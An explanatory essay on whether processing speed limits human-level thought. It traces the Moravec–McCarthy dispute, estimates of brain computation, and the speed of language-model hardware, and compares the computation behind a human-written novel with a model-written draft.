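# Whether raw processing speed matters for human-level thinking, with sustained creative writing as the test

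## What the question means, and the 1976 dispute over computing power

Researchers in artificial intelligence have disagreed since the 1950s about what keeps machines short of human thought. Some think computers have been too slow or too small, and that most of the other obstacles will fall away with enough computing power. Others think computers have long been powerful enough, but nobody knows the right program. The question also applies to people, since brains run at some speed too, and a faster mind might or might not be a better one.

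Writing a novel is a good test case because it takes great ability but has almost no deadline. Plot, characters and style must hold together over hundreds of pages and many sittings, which exposes any weakness in memory or planning. A pilot who reaches the right decision a minute late has failed, but nobody can tell from a finished chapter whether it took a week or a year to write. A system that differed from a human novelist only in speed could write equally good novels by taking longer. If a system's novels stay poor however long it works on them, it probably lacks something other than speed.

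### Speed, throughput and work

The word "speed" covers several quantities, and one can rise while another stays the same. If a restaurant kitchen has ten cooks who each complete 60 small steps an hour, such as chopping an onion or heating a pan, its *serial speed* is 60 steps an hour. This is the rate at which it completes steps when each one needs the result of the one before. Its *throughput*, the number of steps all the cooks complete in an hour, is 600. Over a five-hour evening, the *total work*, throughput multiplied by time, is 3,000 steps. A sauce that takes 30 steps in strict order has a *serial depth* of 30, the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. The sauce takes half an hour whether the kitchen has one cook or ten, because more cooks raise the throughput but not the serial speed. Strictly speaking, raw speed is serial speed, though people often use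 the phrase for throughput.

*Training compute* is the total computation used to make an AI system, and *inference compute* is the total computation the finished system uses to produce an answer. Engineers count both in *FLOP*, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The AI systems that now write fiction are *language models*, which write by predicting one *token* after another. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens.

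Psychologists use *mental speed* to mean how quickly a person does tasks so simple that anyone could do them given time. It differs from *working memory*, the small amount of information that a person can hold in mind and work with at once.

### Turing's margin of safety

The view that speed is not the obstacle is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His first sample question asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the respondent declines, claiming to be no good at poetry. The next asks for the sum of two five-digit numbers, and the respondent waits about 30 seconds before giving an answer that is wrong by a hundred. A computer could add the numbers at once, so a machine playing the game would have to pause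 on purpose.

Turing thought the main obstacle was software, writing that "the problem is mainly one of programming". Engineers would also have to make some advances, mostly in storage. He cited estimates of the brain's capacity between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, leaned towards the low end, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10^9, at any rate against a blind interrogator. That is half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. He thought speed probably didn't need to increase at all, because the parts of a computer comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. This left a "margin of safety" for losses elsewhere.

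Turing also estimated the programming work. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is a little over 10^9, about the same as his storage figure.) He wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it.

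Turing's remark on speed compares one component with one nerve cell, so it is about serial speed. It leaves out how many components work at the same time, and in a brain a great many do.

Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) were a little more cautious in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They allowed that the speed and memory of computers at the time might be insufficient for many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

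### Moravec's factor of a million

Hans Moravec, one of John McCarthy's students at Stanford, made the most direct attack on this view. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) argued that a vast shortage of computing power was distorting the whole field. He worked on computer vision, using a PDP-10. This computer cost about half a million dollars new and had become standard equipment for AI research, as he explained in a later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978).

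He began with the eye, treating what it sees as a picture of a million pixels because the optic nerve has about a million fibres. Neurons near the retina apply simple operations to that picture, such as picking out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one such operation, so if the cortex computes as intensively as the retina does, each picture goes through a thousand operations. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a full million-pixel picture. A PDP-10 running tightly written code needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million.

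Moravec then granted that a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture, so he cut his estimate about tenfold, to 100,000 PDP-10s. The weakest part of the estimate is the figure of a thousand operations, which he based on the thickness of a piece of tissue.

He also wanted a yardstick that did not depend on vision. A stationary rock does little computing, he reasoned, because one can predict everything it will do, whereas a thing that computes a lot changes state quickly and in ways that are hard to predict. Suppose that a machine can go from its present state to any of $N$ next states, and that the $i$-th of these has probability $p_i$ and takes time $t_i$ to reach. Its compute power, in bits per second, is then

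$$CP = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{-p_i \log_2 p_i}{t_i}$$

When all the next states are equally likely and take the same time $t$, this reduces to $\log_2(N)/t$.

Moravec counted 2^5 instructions, 2^4 accumulators (the registers that hold numbers in use) and 2^18 memory locations for the PDP-10. This gives 2^27 possible next states every microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. He called this an extreme upper bound, because many different sequences of instructions end in the same state. When he corrected for instructions whose order makes no difference, the figure fell to 8.5 million. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change once a millisecond. That comes to 40 trillion bits per second, about 1.5 million times the PDP-10's upper figure and 4.7 million times the lower one. Moravec gave the ratio as "about a million". He made no matching deduction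 for the brain because he assumed that evolution uses neurons reasonably efficiently, so the comparison somewhat favours the brain.

The formula cannot tell one fast machine from two slow ones. Run a PDP-10 at double speed, and it produces 27 bits every half microsecond, or 54 million bits per second. Put two ordinary PDP-10s side by side, working independently, and the pair has 2^27 × 2^27 = 2^54 possible next states every microsecond, which is again 54 million bits per second. Moravec listed both properties openly, and they suited his plan, which was to close the gap by wiring together a large number of cheap processors. What he called power is throughput. (Two machines cannot always stand in for one fast one, for the same reason that a second cook does not hurry the sauce.)

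Turing and Moravec hardly disagree about the numbers once serial speed is distinguished from throughput. By Moravec's figures, a neuron can change state a thousand times a second and a PDP-10 carries out a million instructions a second. The machine was therefore a thousand times faster in serial speed, the same margin Turing gave, while the brain had at least a million times more throughput.

Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the five after that, which would have put the price of a human-equivalent machine at a million dollars by 1986. But as Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, the computers that AI researchers could actually use stayed at around a million instructions per second until about 1990, and in 1998 he forecast that cheap machines with enough power would arrive in the 2020s.

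### The reply in McCarthy's directory

Seventeen days after the date on Moravec's essay, someone at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory saved a page of remarks on it, titled *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). The file is unsigned. It is in a directory labelled JMC, which was McCarthy's login code according to SAILDART (2020), an account of the laboratory's archived computer files.

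The opinions are certainly McCarthy's. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote under his own name that the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Moravec, his student, remembered him writing in many essays that existing computers were adequate and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy very probably wrote the comments, though the file is not conclusive.

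The commenter doubted that more computing power was sufficient or even necessary for human-level intelligence. The commenter saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of 1976 would produce it even on machines a billion times more powerful, a thousand times beyond what Moravec was asking for. The commenter also held that the computers of the time, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and "perhaps human-level vision", a more tentative claim about the area Moravec had chosen.

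The claim about present computers is hard to test because nobody has written a human-level program for a machine the size of a PDP-10 or shown that one cannot exist. McCarthy made the claim even harder to refute by holding that whenever computers need a lot of computation to do as well as people, the designers must not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. By that rule, even a complete success through sheer computing power would have counted as evidence that the designers didn't understand the task well enough.

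### The slow-demonstration test

Moravec wrote that most AI problems had "known brute force solutions" that were impractical only because the machines of the time were too weak. A brute-force solution relies on large amounts of computation instead of a clever shortcut. In the sharpest item in the 1976 comments, the commenter called Moravec's claim "simply false" and used his own arithmetic against it.

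A PDP-10 takes 160 seconds to perform one operation on a million-pixel picture. A thousand operations, the full depth of the visual cortex on Moravec's account, take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. That is far too slow for a robot crossing a room but manageable for a research project, and the commenter pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The KL-10, a newer model about five times as fast, would take 32,000 seconds, or a little under nine hours. The discount that Moravec himself had allowed, from 1.6 million down to 100,000, would cut the 44 hours to less than three, and the commenter thought that discount too small. So if the brute-force solution to vision was really known, someone could demonstrate it on a single photograph over a weekend.

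Moravec's essay contained no such demonstration. He had estimated how many operations the visual system performs, given a couple of examples of what they might be, and said that successive layers presumably yield more and more abstract descriptions of the scene. But he did not say which thousand operations, in which order, turn a million points of light into "a chair behind a table", a list that would have been the program itself. He nevertheless kept the sentence about known solutions in the 1978 version.

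More generally, suppose a system lacks only speed and takes *k* times as long as a person. Then a task that takes the person a time *T* takes the system *k* × *T*, and the result is just as good. If *k* × *T* is a tolerable wait, one can test this by running the system. A good result means that only speed was missing. If the result is bad, the system lacks something else too, and a faster machine running the same program would only produce the bad result sooner.

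How useful this is depends on the size of *k*. If *k* is Moravec's 1.6 million, a tenth of a second of seeing takes 44 hours, which is practical, but ten seconds of thought before a reply takes half a year, and a novel that takes its author 1,000 hours would take the machine more than 180,000 years. If the shortfall was as large for writing a novel as for vision, nobody in 1976 could have run the test on one. If *k* is ten, the same novel takes about fourteen months of continuous running, and many human novelists take longer than that.

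The factor for vision may not carry over to writing. Moravec himself, in 1978, tied the shortfall to "those functions for which humans are specially wired", and wrote that computers were worst at seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning. *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay on the history of computing and AI, similarly says that the belief that existing hardware suffices "can seem plausible for reasoning, but it is preposterous for sensing". Fiction resembles reasoning in that a manuscript contains far less data than a stream of images, but a novelist also relies on a great deal of common sense about how people behave, most of it unconscious. The two sides could not agree on how much computation that common sense takes.

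Memory complicates the test as well. A slow machine can run longer, but a machine with too little storage may not be able to run the program at all. Moravec later said that the PDP-10 had needed enormously more memory and speed. Its main memory held about 9.4 million bits, roughly a hundredth of what Turing had thought might be enough for the imitation game. The lack of memory probably does not help Moravec's case in the vision example. A million-pixel picture at eight bits per pixel is 8 million bits, and the machine's disk channel could move 6.4 million bits a second, so fetching a picture from disk would have added a second or two to an operation that already took 160 seconds. The memory objection is stronger for a program that has to draw on a lifetime of knowledge.

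### Fast machines and the search for programs

Moravec's second argument is about how people develop a program in the first place, and the slow-demonstration test does not apply to it.

He compared the problem to flight. Birds and insects had shown that flight was possible, but people who tried to fly with weak engines, as Samuel Langley did with his steam-powered aircraft, found it very difficult. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, even a roof shingle, and builders can work out the details of lift and turbulence once they have some bad aeroplanes to learn from. He thought AI researchers were doing the reverse. Their machines could not run methods that needed a lot of computation, so they looked for methods that needed little, without any evidence that such methods existed.

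Moravec argued that more computing power would let researchers try competing schemes and compare them by experiment, and that the results would suggest improvements. Researchers could also write in convenient languages that use more computing time but save human time. By his estimate, a program in interpreted Lisp ran 10 to 100 times slower than one in hand-written machine code but took much less work to produce. Better programming tools would, in turn, help people build still better ones. The early results would be ugly and inefficient, but the work would finish sooner because machines would do more of it.

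In the vision example, suppose that a researcher does not know which thousand operations to apply and wants to try 1,000 different combinations, each on a single picture. At 44 hours a run, the experiment would take about five years, compared with under three minutes on a machine a million times more powerful. One slow run is enough to demonstrate an existing program, but finding that program may take thousands of runs, most of them failures. A shortage of computing power can therefore delay the discovery of a program that would run on the slower machine.

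The second item in the 1976 comments is a partial concession that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power". The two positions are therefore surprisingly compatible, because one can believe that a PDP-10 could in principle run an intelligent program and also that nobody would find that program by working on a PDP-10.

They still differ on how far the search depends on computing power. Two decades later, the economist Robin Hanson pressed Moravec on this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He observed that progress had followed computer speed in fields such as chess and image analysis, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought those fields were limited by processing power. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge, where the work lay in getting enough facts into the program, and Hanson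 saw no particular reason for faster hardware to set the pace there. Moravec answered that McCarthy and others had made a giant mistake in trying to skim intelligence off the conscious surface of thought. The unconscious part, he said, needed trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. That reply concedes much of Hanson's point, because a faster processor does not by itself supply the knowledge.

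Hanson also asked whether, if computing power was what mattered, one should dismiss most researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with a supercomputer each would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time, since many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

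## How fast brains and AI hardware work

Moravec's 1976 estimate treated each neuron as a switch that could flip a thousand times a second. Real neurons signal much less often. A neuron signals with *spikes*, brief electrical pulses that travel down a long fibre called the axon to *synapses*, its junctions with other neurons. There, a spike can trigger the release of a chemical that makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire.

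Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the average is far lower. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) found that neurons in living animals usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Even that may be too high, because recordings tend to pick up the busiest cells. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Carlsmith gave most weight to these energy limits and settled on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

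Spikes also travel slowly, at about 1 metre a second in the thinnest fibres and about 100 metres a second in the thickest, whereas light in an optical cable travels at 200 million metres a second. A spike takes between 1.5 and 150 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), an online essay, suggests that the entire cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is a workaround for these delays. The delays are well established, but this explanation of the cerebellum is a minority guess.

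### A hundred steps in half a second

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the speed of neurons to estimate how many steps in a row the brain can take during a quick task, in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and people can recognise a face or name a picture in about half a second. At five milliseconds a step, that leaves time for about a hundred steps in a row. Recognising a face takes far more than a hundred operations, so the brain must carry out a huge number of them at each step.

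If the visual cortex applies a thousand operations to each picture, as Moravec describes, most of them must happen in parallel.

The limit of a hundred serial steps applies only to acts that take half a second. At the same rate, a person can take up to 2,000 steps in ten seconds of thought and 720 million in 1,000 hours of writing. Slow neurons therefore rule out long chains of reasoning at a glance, but they hardly limit the number of serial steps that can go into writing a novel.

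### Estimates of the brain's throughput

Throughput is much harder to estimate than serial speed, because it depends on how much computing each neuron does. Carlsmith's main method was to count the signals between neurons and estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce each signal's effect.

The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. The simplest model of one arrival is a single addition. The spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, so a program can add that amount to a running total. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per arrival in case more of the detail matters, such as the way the effect of a spike builds up and fades over several milliseconds. The calculation is then

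$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}\text{ synapses}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1\text{ spikes/s}) \times (1\text{ to }100\text{ FLOP}) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\text{ FLOP/s}$$

The program must also work out when each neuron fires. In a shorter account of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith allowed between 100 and a million FLOP per second per neuron for this, which again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second for the whole brain. He thought that learning would probably fit in the same range. The brain also uses other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, but he guessed that these would add little because most are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

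Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. These are the judgements of one person, trained in philosophy, and he was open about how little neuroscientists know. For instance, they have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody had yet built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

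Other estimates provide only limited support. Most earlier ones also multiplied synapses by firing rates and gave figures between 10^12 and 10^17, but they would all be unreliable if that method is wrong. Carlsmith also tried scaling up from the retina. Moravec had put the retina at 10^9 calculations a second by assuming that it only detects edges and motion, which scales to between 10^12 and 10^15 for the whole brain. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's actual signals use far more arithmetic, and scaling up from them gives 10^16 to 10^20. Physics sets a rough upper limit, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Anders Sandberg calculated in 2016 that a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second.

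The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is also an estimate of how much computing would be enough to match the brain, though it is easy to misread as the brain's own speed. Carlsmith compared the problem to wanting to build a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. One can work out a number of bricks that would surely do the same job, but this isn't the smallest number that would do, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals".

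The smallest number could be much lower. *Thoughts on hardware* points out that a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes far more work. Modelling every synapse may be wasteful in the same way. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz, but a programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly had trouble making his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC. The essay therefore proposes cutting the brain estimate by a factor of perhaps 100 and treats 10^14 FLOP per second as more than enough, though it admits that it has no justification for that factor. The argument does show that the brain estimate is probably too high, and Carlsmith also found the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one.

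Simulating a brain takes memory as well as arithmetic. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated from behaviour that people take in, think through and act on information at only about 10 bits a second. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

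Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so one might expect each keystroke to carry five or six bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and each character carries only about one bit on average. Skilled typists rely on this, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. The calculation is

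$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

The average typist types 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024), which works out to about 4 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it, to test whether finger movements are the bottleneck. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits a second. The champion at memorising shuffled cards took in about 18 bits a second, and the champion at memorising binary digits about 5. Their table also has higher values, such as 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so "about 10"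 can be off by a factor of five. That error is small compared with the gap between behaviour and the senses. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye at 1.6 billion bits a second, more than a hundred million times the figure of 10 for behaviour.

Zheng and Meister also wrote that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about as much information as the entire person, at 2 bits a spike and a few spikes a second. This comparison is less reliable, because they cited the same paper by Lennie from which Carlsmith took an average of 0.16 spikes a second. At that rate, a neuron would transmit only about a third of a bit a second.

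The most obvious objection is that people do a lot without being aware of it. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Zheng and Meister had considered a different sort of unconscious processing, in which experience slowly rewires the brain. Kittens raised among vertical stripes develop a slightly different visual cortex. But the change reflects only that edges in their world cover 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, and log₂(180/40) is about 2 bits. The example is a little too convenient, because the angle of stripes is very simple to learn. It is little help in estimating how much a person absorbs from decades of listening to other people talk.

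That question bears on Moravec's claim, in his reply to Hanson, that unconscious thought needs trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Zheng and Meister estimate that someone who memorised 10 bits every second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 billion bytes. If they are right about unconscious learning, Moravec's figure is hundreds of times too high.

The brain can do a lot of computing even when behaviour produces few bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that this measure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. Hitting a key harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same. The measure also leaves out the work behind a choice. A chess player who picks one of 32 equally likely moves produces 5 bits, whether the choice took a second or an hour.

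A 100,000-word novel contains about 500,000 bits at one bit per character, and a fast typist could copy it in 14 hours. A novelist who spends 1,000 hours on it averages 0.14 bits a second, about a seventieth of the typist's rate. The novelist isn't typing for most of that time, and most of the capacity that Zheng and Meister measured goes unused.

Zheng and Meister found one limit that bears directly on serial speed: people seem to pursue only one line of deliberate thought at a time, even though the eye and the early parts of the visual system process a whole scene at once. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although examining them all together would be a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister suggested that this limit may be inherited from the brains of early animals, which only had to steer one body along one path.

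### Clock rates and tokens per second

People who argue that machines think faster than humans usually compare how often neurons fire with the speed of a chip's clock, the signal that keeps its circuits in step. Most AI models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, whose clocks tick more than a billion times a second. That looks more than ten million times faster than a neuron firing 100 times a second.

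*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online essay written when the H100 was Nvidia's newest AI chip, explains why clock speed is a misleading measure of how fast an AI thinks. One clock tick is far too short for a chip to do anything useful for a language model. Nvidia's A100, an older chip, runs at up to 1.41 billion ticks a second. It needs about 30 ticks to read from its nearest store of data and at least 200 to read from the next one. Running a language model mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, and even a small multiplication takes the A100 at least 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks. The chip uses its arithmetic units efficiently only on bigger multiplications, which take about 100 microseconds each.

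These multiplications have to happen in order. A large model has around 100 layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before and needs at least two multiplications in a row. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications for one token take 20 milliseconds, or 28 million clock cycles. The model must finish one token before it starts the next, so it writes at most 50 tokens, or about 37 words, a second.

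The chip can process many people's requests during the same 20 milliseconds, which raises its throughput but doesn't get text to any one reader sooner.

The hundred-step argument puts the brain at about 200 neural steps a second, while the chip performs 10,000 grid multiplications a second. By this measure the chip is about 50 times faster, far less than ten million times. The comparison is loose, because a grid multiplication involves far more arithmetic than one neuron's response.

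Specialised hardware is much faster. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* reports a 2025 test in which chips from Cerebras, which builds very large AI processors, ran a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at 1,500 tokens a second. That is more than 1,000 words a second, far faster than any human can write. The author sees plenty of room for improvement. Engineers could run chips at higher clock speeds with better cooling, build one model's parameters permanently into the circuits, or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The author guesses that a program which took that system 1.5 seconds to write might eventually take 10 milliseconds, but this is speculation about hardware that nobody has built.

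*Processor clock speeds* nevertheless concludes from throughput that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of its day thought faster than people. It assumes the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as one H100, and calculates that this much computing power could run a large model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Each token therefore takes very little computation by the brain's standards. That is a fair point about the amount of computation, but it doesn't make the model slow. A system that finishes a page in 15 seconds produces pages faster than a person who takes an hour, even if it does much less computing and the page is worse.

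### The work that goes into a novel

Suppose a novelist spends 1,000 hours, or 3.6 million seconds, writing a 100,000-word novel. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, the novel takes roughly 3.6 × 10^21 operations, 3.6 million times as many as the brain performs in one second.

The estimate for AI hardware is based on a hypothetical language model that uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token. Each of these parameters is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 10^11 FLOP. *Processor clock speeds* gives this figure as the low end of the range for the leading models of its day. A draft of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens and takes about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, the model finishes it in 22 minutes.

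The machine is therefore about 2,700 times faster than the novelist, yet it does some 280,000 times less work. Most of that difference comes from the shorter time, and the rest comes from the rate of work. At 100 tokens a second the model performs about 10^13 FLOP per second, a hundredth of the central estimate for the brain. The result depends heavily on that estimate:

| Brain's assumed throughput (operations per second) | Novelist's total work (operations) | Novelist's work divided by the machine's |
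|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3.6 × 10^19 | 2,800 |
| 10^15 | 3.6 × 10^21 | 280,000 |
| 10^17 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 28 million |

Even in the lowest row, the novelist does thousands of times more computation than the machine. At 10^13 the two compute at the same rate, and the novelist's total is higher only because the machine stops after 22 minutes.

This changes how the slow-demonstration test applies. In 1976 the machine took perhaps a million times as long as a person. A model now takes about 1/2,700 as long as a person to write a single draft of a novel. If the draft is bad, slow hardware can't be the reason, but too little total computation could be. Anyone can check by letting the model plan, write and revise for longer, though the extra work may not improve the text. At 100 tokens a second, a single copy of the model would take more than eleven years to match 3.6 × 10^21 operations. A thousand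 copies could do so in about four days if the work can be divided evenly among them.

The calculation leaves out several things, including *attention*, the part of a language model that compares each new token with the earlier text. Attention takes more computation as the text grows. If the model has 80 layers, each handling 8,000 numbers per token, and compares each new token with the entire draft so far, attention would add about 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP per token on average. This would nearly triple the computation needed for the draft and reduce the central ratio from 280,000 to about 100,000. The correction is large, but small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

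Equating neural and arithmetic operations is more doubtful. Carlsmith's range estimates how much computing power would be enough to do a brain's tasks, so writing a novel could take much less computation than the table suggests. If modelling each synapse uses 100 times more computation than necessary, as *Thoughts on hardware* supposes, the figure in the central row drops to 2,800.

Much of the brain's activity during those 1,000 hours also has nothing to do with the book. The brain keeps the novelist upright, processes sights and smells, and produces unrelated thoughts. Nobody knows what share of the total goes into writing the novel. On the other hand, the 1,000 hours leave out time spent away from writing, when ideas for the book may come on a walk or in the bath.

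Finally, the sum leaves out all computation before the first sentence, including the model's training and the novelist's education. Thirty years of life at 10^15 operations a second come to nearly 10^24 operations, over 250 times the number needed to write the novel.

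## What changes if the same mind runs faster or slower

A novelist and a language model differ in hardware, program and education as well as speed, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of speed. Several philosophers, and one mathematician who also wrote science fiction, have imagined cases in which only the speed changes.

### The Chinese Room and the slow twin

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules to send back answers so good that they take him for a Chinese speaker, though he doesn't understand a word. He argued that a computer running a program has nothing he lacks, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. He was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer would literally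 have a mind. The argument has drawn hundreds of replies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sorts them into groups, one of which concerns speed.

Suppose the man in the room had a rule book containing the hypothetical language model that needs 10^11 arithmetic operations for each token. Working without sleep at one operation a second, he would take about 3,200 years to produce one token, more than 60,000 years to write a twenty-token reply, and about 420 million years to write a 100,000-word novel.

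In *Fast Thinking*, Daniel Dennett (1987) thought that a brain's speed mattered. He started from *Flatland*, a Victorian story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic had objected that such beings couldn't have brains, because nerve fibres on a flat surface cannot cross, and connecting even five points to one another requires a crossing. Dennett answered that signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could be as richly connected as anyone liked, but it would be slower.

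He then argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature has to work out what is happening around it in time to respond, or its complexity is of no practical use. Its speed matters only relative to the pace of events. A creature that thought a hundred times more slowly would lose nothing in a universe where everything important also happened a hundred times more slowly, but in ours it would be "worse than moronic".

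Dennett's main example is a pair of machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. He pictured the slow one as beer cans tied together with string. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world. If it takes half a second to react to a ball, the slow one takes nearly six days. Dennett was prepared to call the fast machine a mind, but not the slow one.

He did not believe that thought appears by magic above some critical speed. He wrote that slowing down the outside world would work as well as speeding up the machine, "if that made sense". It does make sense in a computer simulation, where the twins would perform identically because the programmer can freeze the simulated world until the slow machine has chosen its next move.

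### Dennett's wager

Dennett also defended a more speculative claim, proposition (D), that nobody could program an electronic digital computer to control "the swift, intelligent, intentional activity exhibited by normal human beings". His reason was that even the right program might run too slowly to be useful.

His case for (D) began with the computers of the 1980s, nearly all of which did one thing at a time. Many important computations, such as recognising patterns and searching memory, would take such a machine too long even if its signals travelled at the speed of light over microscopic distances. Only hardware that does many things at once could do them fast enough. Terrence Sejnowski, who studies the brain with computer models, had estimated that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 times faster than the parallel computers of the day. He doubted that existing electronic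 technology could reach that speed.

Dennett then suggested that 10^15 might be far too low. If molecules inside each neuron do some of the computing, a chip that has to simulate them may never keep up, much as the supercomputers of his day could not simulate the weather fast enough to be useful. But the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás had told him that a neuron cannot exploit the speed of its molecules, because their effects spread through the cell too slowly. Dennett judged this part of his own argument "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn".

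Near the start of the chapter he was not convinced that (D) was true, but by the end he called himself a supporter of it. He would bet "a considerable sum" that if he ever saw something move about the world with the real-time cleverness of C-3PO, the talkative robot in *Star Wars*, an organic brain would be controlling it, locally or remotely.

Dennett has not clearly lost this bet, because no robot shown in public has anything like C-3PO's all-round competence. But his reasons for making it have become much weaker. A single H100, an ordinary electronic chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. In typed conversation, language models already produce text many times faster than people speak. Self-driving cars show a computer controlling a body in real time, though only on roads. The philosopher Paul Thagard claimed in 2013 that these cars had refuted the Chinese Room argument, but that goes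 too far, since Searle never denied that a machine could behave well.

The remaining gap between robots and C-3PO may have little to do with speed. Someone could test this by putting a robot's program in a simulated kitchen that pauses while the program decides what to do. If it still drops the plates, faster hardware would not fix the problem.

Dennett thought that if computers turned out to be too slow, this would matter much less to AI as a science than to AI as engineering. Researchers would find it harder to test their theories, but the theories could still be correct.

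### Whether a slow mind is still a mind

Searle told Dennett that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant" to whether something has a mind. He said a robot that coped perfectly with the world might be "a total zombie", with no mental life. He granted that silicon chips might reproduce a brain's behaviour in real time, which Dennett doubted. In a later exchange in the New York Review of Books, prompted by an article in its 16 November 1995 issue, Searle accused Dennett of assuming that anything that behaves as if it had mental states must have them. The Chinese Room was meant to challenge that assumption.

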